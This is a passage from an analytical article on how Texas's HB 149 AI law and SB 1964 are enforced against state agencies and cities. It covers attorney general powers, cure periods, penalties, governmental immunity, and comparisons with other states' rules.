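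The reverse is true of face recognition. New Hampshire's act prohibits state agencies from using real-time, remote biometric identification for surveillance in public spaces, unless police have a warrant. Montana's act restricts AI surveillance of public spaces, with exceptions, and a separate 2023 state law governs police use of face recognition in more detail.

Washington's 2020 law covers only face recognition and gives police the most detailed rules of the three. As enacted, it requires state and local agencies to get a warrant before using the technology for ongoing surveillance, real-time identification or persistent tracking. It makes exceptions for emergencies and for court orders to find missing people or identify the dead. Police may not rely on a match alone to establish probable cause, and agencies must publish an accountability report on the system they use. These rules apply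 regardless of the agency's intent and whether or not the use infringes some other right.

Washington's law also covers the analysis of faces in still and video images, which Texas excludes from its definition of biometric data. A Seattle detective who runs a still from a shop camera through a face recognition system can't make an arrest on the match alone, a limit that HB 149 doesn't place on police in Texas.

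## Who can enforce the rules against an agency, and how did commentators judge them?

The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) gives the state attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the disclosure rule and the two bans, with one exception. A licensing agency may add its own sanctions against a licence holder whom a court has already found in violation. Residents can't sue under the chapter because it creates no private right of action. They can complain to the attorney general, who decides whether to act.

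### A complaint about a city chatbot

The act requires the attorney general to provide an online form for complaints, such as one from a resident who was not told that the chatbot on a city water department's billing page was AI. The deadline for the form is 1 September 2026, eight months after the rules took effect.

By June 2026 the Texas Attorney General's office was taking complaints about AI systems through its existing privacy form. Its *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* says the form is for personal information mishandled "by a business" and tells people to have the business's name and address ready. It mentions neither HB 149 nor public bodies, so a resident complaining about a city's AI system could enter the city's name but would have to guess that this was allowed.

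The attorney general's power to investigate under the act depends on the complaint form. Once a complaint arrives through it, the office may issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. The act doesn't provide for a demand based on a newspaper story or a letter. It also describes the form as one for a "consumer", so a visitor from Oklahoma may be unable to trigger an investigation even though the two bans protect him.

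In the demand, the attorney general can ask the city what the system is for, what data it was trained on, what goes in and comes out, how well it performs, and how staff monitor it. Little of this matters for a missing chatbot notice, since the attorney general's staff can check the page themselves. It would matter much more in a social scoring case, which depends on what the city meant the score to do. A city that bought its system may not know what data it was trained on.

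If the attorney general concludes that the city broke the act, the office must notify the city in writing and identify the provisions it violated, even if no one has filed a complaint. The city can then avoid a lawsuit if, within 60 days, it fixes the problem and states in writing that it has done so, documented how, and changed its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Here the city would only need to add one sentence above the chatbot's text box, and residents who had already used the chatbot would get nothing.

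During those 60 days the attorney general can't sue, even for an injunction. The delay is harmless if the violation is a missing chatbot notice, but a city with an unlawful trust score could keep holding up people's permits.

### Penalties and defences

If the city does nothing, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, an injunction and legal costs. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers uncurable. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. A false statement about a cure carries the same penalty as a curable violation, which seems lenient. The Texas Tribune reported a maximum fine of $100,000 while the bill was pending, but in the final act that figure caps only the extra penalty a licensing agency can impose.

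The act doesn't define "curable" or what counts as one violation. A chatbot that talked to 500 people without the required notice would bring penalties of at least $5 million if each uninformed resident is a separate violation, but at most $12,000 plus any daily penalties if the missing notice is a single violation.

Several of the defences fit companies better than cities. The act presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, yet none of the three government rules depends on whether an agency was careful. The presumption seems to be left over from HB 1709, which imposed a duty of care. A defendant is also not liable if someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. And the attorney general can't collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed, which greatly weakens the ban on *developing* biometric identification.

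The broadest defence covers a defendant that "discovers" its own violation through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through internal review if it substantially complies with a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Feedback from anyone who believes a violation has occurred also counts. If the clause is read literally, the resident's emailed complaint to the water department would give the city a defence, and the attorney general's own notice might too. The clause doesn't require the city to fix the violation it discovers.

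A court would probably reject that reading. The Texas Legislature's *Code Construction Act* (1985), which sets the general rules for reading Texas codes, presumes that lawmakers intended the whole of a statute to be effective and its results to be reasonable. A city attorney would still have good reason to raise the defence.

### Can the state collect money from a city?

The penalties apply to a "person", which under section 311.005 of the Code Construction Act normally includes public bodies, so a city can violate HB 149.

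The state may not be able to sue an agency for money, because public bodies in Texas are immune from lawsuits unless the legislature waives that immunity. Section 311.034 of the Texas Government Code requires a waiver to be clear and unambiguous, and says that using the word "person" doesn't show an intent to waive immunity unless no other reading is reasonable. HB 149 contains no express waiver.

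This rule applies even when the state is the one suing. In 2001 a city of Galveston water line burst and allegedly caused $180,872.53 in damage to a state highway, and the attorney general sued the city. In *City of Galveston v. State of Texas*, Brister (2007) wrote for a 5–4 majority of the Texas Supreme Court that the city was immune because no statute clearly allowed the suit. He argued that the case was really about which taxpayers should bear the cost. He also doubted that courts could make a city pay, and wondered whether they would have to seize its parks or buses.

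Both concerns apply equally to a civil penalty. But the case was about damages, and Brister set aside an earlier ruling on penalties because a statute had unambiguously made cities liable for them.

The attorney general's best argument is that if the penalty clause doesn't apply to governments, almost nobody could be penalized for violating the two bans. The city could reply that the attorney general can still ask for an injunction, and that exempting governments from penalties is a reasonable reading of the act.

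The city could also point out that the legislature waived immunity in earlier laws but included no similar waiver in HB 149. The Texas Legislature's *Tex. Gov't Code § 752.056* (2017) sets a civil penalty for local bodies that break a law on immigration enforcement, and states that the immunity of the state, counties and cities "is waived and abolished" to that extent. The Texas Legislature (2023) put a similar waiver in a law that lets people challenge local regulations.

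The city seems to have the stronger case, though no court appears to have ruled on the point under HB 149.

The Texas attorney general's office seeks penalties from cities when a statute is aimed at them. In *State of Texas’ Original Petition for Civil Penalties*, it sought more than $1 million from Dallas for keeping licensed handgun carriers out of a theatre. In a dispute over Fair Park under the same statute, it gave Dallas 15 days to cure the violation, compared with the 60 days HB 149 allows.

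### Injunctions and state agencies

An injunction is a more realistic threat. Texas courts allow ultra vires suits, in which a plaintiff sues an official for acting without legal authority and asks the court to order the official to obey the law in future. A suit over the water department's chatbot could therefore name the official who runs the department. In a case against Austin, the Texas Attorney General argued that immunity doesn't apply when the state brings an ultra vires claim.

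The state could sue the city itself more easily if the city had acted by ordinance. In *The State of Texas v. City of San Marcos* (2025), the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals let the state sue over a city ordinance that stopped police from making most arrests for possessing small amounts of marijuana, and it sent the case back for a temporary injunction. The waiver of immunity in that case came from a statute on challenges to ordinances, so it would help against a city council that created a trust score by ordinance, but probably not against a department that started using a chatbot without an ordinance.

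The attorney general also has to be more careful about timing when suing a city than when suing a company. Under section 311.034, notice and other conditions for bringing a suit are jurisdictional when the defendant is a governmental entity, so a court would have no power to hear a case filed before the 60 days ended.

The attorney general usually represents state agencies in court, so in a penalty suit the office would be suing its own client, and one part of the state would be paying another. Brister thought that suits between state bodies would badly disrupt their budgets, and noted that the legislature prefers to have administrators and accountants settle such disputes. If a state agency breaks the disclosure rule, the most likely consequence is legal advice from the attorney general.

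### Enforcement so far, and a new attorney general

No HB 149 action against a public body appears to have been reported. Attorney General Ken Paxton has been more active against companies. Smalley (2026) reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that Paxton sued OpenAI in October 2026 under the state's deceptive trade practices laws.

Paxton's term ends in January 2027. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset* that Johnson beat Mayes Middleton in November to become the first Democrat to lead the office in almost 30 years. Both were state senators when the Senate passed HB 149 unanimously, so both voted for it. That vote is weak evidence of how Johnson will enforce the law. He may be keener than Paxton to pursue public bodies, but he will face the same immunity problem and will have the same agencies as clients.

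### Oversight without a lawsuit

HB 149 also adds AI to the periodic reviews of whether each Texas state agency should continue to exist. Reviewers must now assess how the agency uses AI and how it oversees AI among the people it regulates. Abolition is a serious threat in principle, but a poor chatbot notice is unlikely to lead to it. Agencies must also include AI systems in the technology inventories they compile for the state.

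SB 1964 goes further by requiring each state agency to evaluate the purpose of every AI system it has deployed and the measures it takes against risk, and to confirm that it follows a state code of ethics for AI. HB 149 and SB 1964 amend the same two sections of the Government Code in different words, but under the Code Construction Act, courts must harmonize such amendments where they can, and an agency can easily comply with both.

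The strictest duties in SB 1964 apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are specifically intended to make a consequential decision by themselves or to be a controlling factor in one. The definition excludes systems that do narrow procedural tasks or prepare for an assessment. If the AI system's ranking of households applying for help with their water bills determines who gets the money, it looks like a heightened scrutiny system, but the city could argue that it only prepares the files for a clerk.

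Before deploying such a system, a state agency or local government must document its security risks, performance and transparency measures, and must do so again after any material change. Local governments must also review their use of these systems and give the Department of Information Resources the review on request. State agencies and their vendors must assess the risk of unlawful harm to protected groups, which restores a little of what HB 1709 would have required of businesses. These impact assessments are confidential and exempt from the state's public information law, so a person rejected by the system can't read them.

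The department must write the code of ethics and the minimum standards as formal rules, and state agencies and local governments must adopt them. The code has to cover human oversight, fairness, privacy and redress, among other things, and follow NIST's general framework for AI risk. Educate Texas' *Texas Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape* (2025) reports that the department released a draft code in November 2025. The paper links the draft to rulemaking under HB 149, but SB 1964 is the law that requires the code.

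SB 1964 has its own enforcement system and does not fine agencies. An agency that learns of a violation must report it to the attorney general, who can seek an injunction. Vendors face more pressure. After giving a vendor two written notices and two chances to fix the violation, a state agency may cancel the contract, and a vendor that loses more than one contract this way can be barred from state work.

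The law also calls for a separate complaint page, open to any "person", not just consumers. Complainants may ask the Department of Information Resources for an explanation, an option HB 149 doesn't offer. The attorney general must report to the legislature on these complaints by 30 November of each even-numbered year, so the first report was due in November 2026.

SB 1964 may also have opened a gap by creating a programme in which public bodies can test vendors' AI systems without fully complying with "otherwise applicable regulations". HB 149's own testing programme, for companies, expressly keeps the disclosure rule and the bans in force, but SB 1964 has no such clause. The gap is probably narrow because SB 1964's programme covers only work before deployment.

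### Public inventories in other states

Connecticut, Maryland and New York rely more on publication. Connecticut's SB 1103 of 2023 requires a yearly public inventory of state agencies' AI systems, including each system's vendor and whether it makes or supports decisions. An agency can't introduce a new system until an assessment shows that it won't cause unlawful discrimination or a disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group whatever the intent. Neither Texas law requires the state to publish its inventory, and under HB 149 a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent to discriminate.

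Maryland's SB 818 of 2024 focuses on high-risk systems. State agencies must list them and assess their impact, and can't buy or deploy new ones that don't meet the state technology department's policies.

New York's LOADinG Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, required state agencies to publish impact assessments and to have meaningful human review when they used automated systems for decisions on benefits and other matters affecting people's rights. Amendments in early 2025 cut back these requirements, leaving mainly a public inventory of agencies' automated decision tools and protections for state workers.

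Connecticut residents can look up which AI systems a state agency uses before anything goes wrong, whereas Texans have to rely on the notices or complain. However, the Texas laws cover cities and counties, while these three mainly cover state agencies.

### What commentators thought

The best-known judgements of HB 149 come from the Tribune's article, published after the Senate vote and before the House accepted the Senate's changes. Most concern the whole bill, especially its effect on companies.

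Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin liked the bill's focus on real harms but thought that laws of this kind often amount to "nice words and sentiments", and that this one would be effective only if citizens could sue companies. His point is at least as strong for government, because the attorney general is a less natural opponent for a state agency than for a technology firm. But a right to sue would not be enough for residents seeking money from a city, because they would face the same immunity as the attorney general unless the legislature waived it. Residents can still sue under federal civil rights law over violations of their constitutional rights, and HB 149 can't take that right away.

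David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a research institute in Austin, testified for the bill. He said its goal was "compliance rather than punishment" and that it gave industry clear rules without a flood of lawsuits. He expected the online complaints to make the attorney general "a new sheriff in Texas' digital town". Dunmoyer was thinking of industry, but his argument for compliance is arguably stronger for cities, since taxpayers would pay a city's fine. His prediction about the attorney general is less convincing for state agencies, because the attorney general normally defends them.

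Sherri Greenberg, an assistant dean at the University of Texas at Austin who works with state and local government, saw the task as protecting privacy and transparency without stifling innovation. She noted that the attorney general could act wherever an AI system was based. This matters for out-of-state companies but makes almost no difference for a Texas city.

Anton Dahbura, co-director of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, took no side on whether to regulate AI but doubted that lawmakers understood it. He argued that AI is a broad and changing set of techniques, so rules aimed at the technology may be unenforceable. He wanted the law to hold people accountable for harm whatever tools they use. Dunmoyer praised the bill for a similar focus on outcomes, so the two men disagreed more about whether lawmakers were writing a good law than about what one looks like.

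Dahbura's objection is somewhat persuasive against the social scoring ban. The ban wouldn't apply if a city clerk calculated the civic trust scores by hand, although the harm would be the same. The objection is weaker against the disclosure rule because that rule exists to tell people about the technology.

Law firms advising companies often contrasted the act with Colorado's 2024 law, which as passed imposed a duty of reasonable care and required impact assessments for high-risk systems. By comparison, the Texas act requires little of businesses, and it bans only intentional discrimination. The contrast is a poor guide to the government rules, because an agency that omits the chatbot notice violates the act regardless of its intent or whether anyone was harmed.
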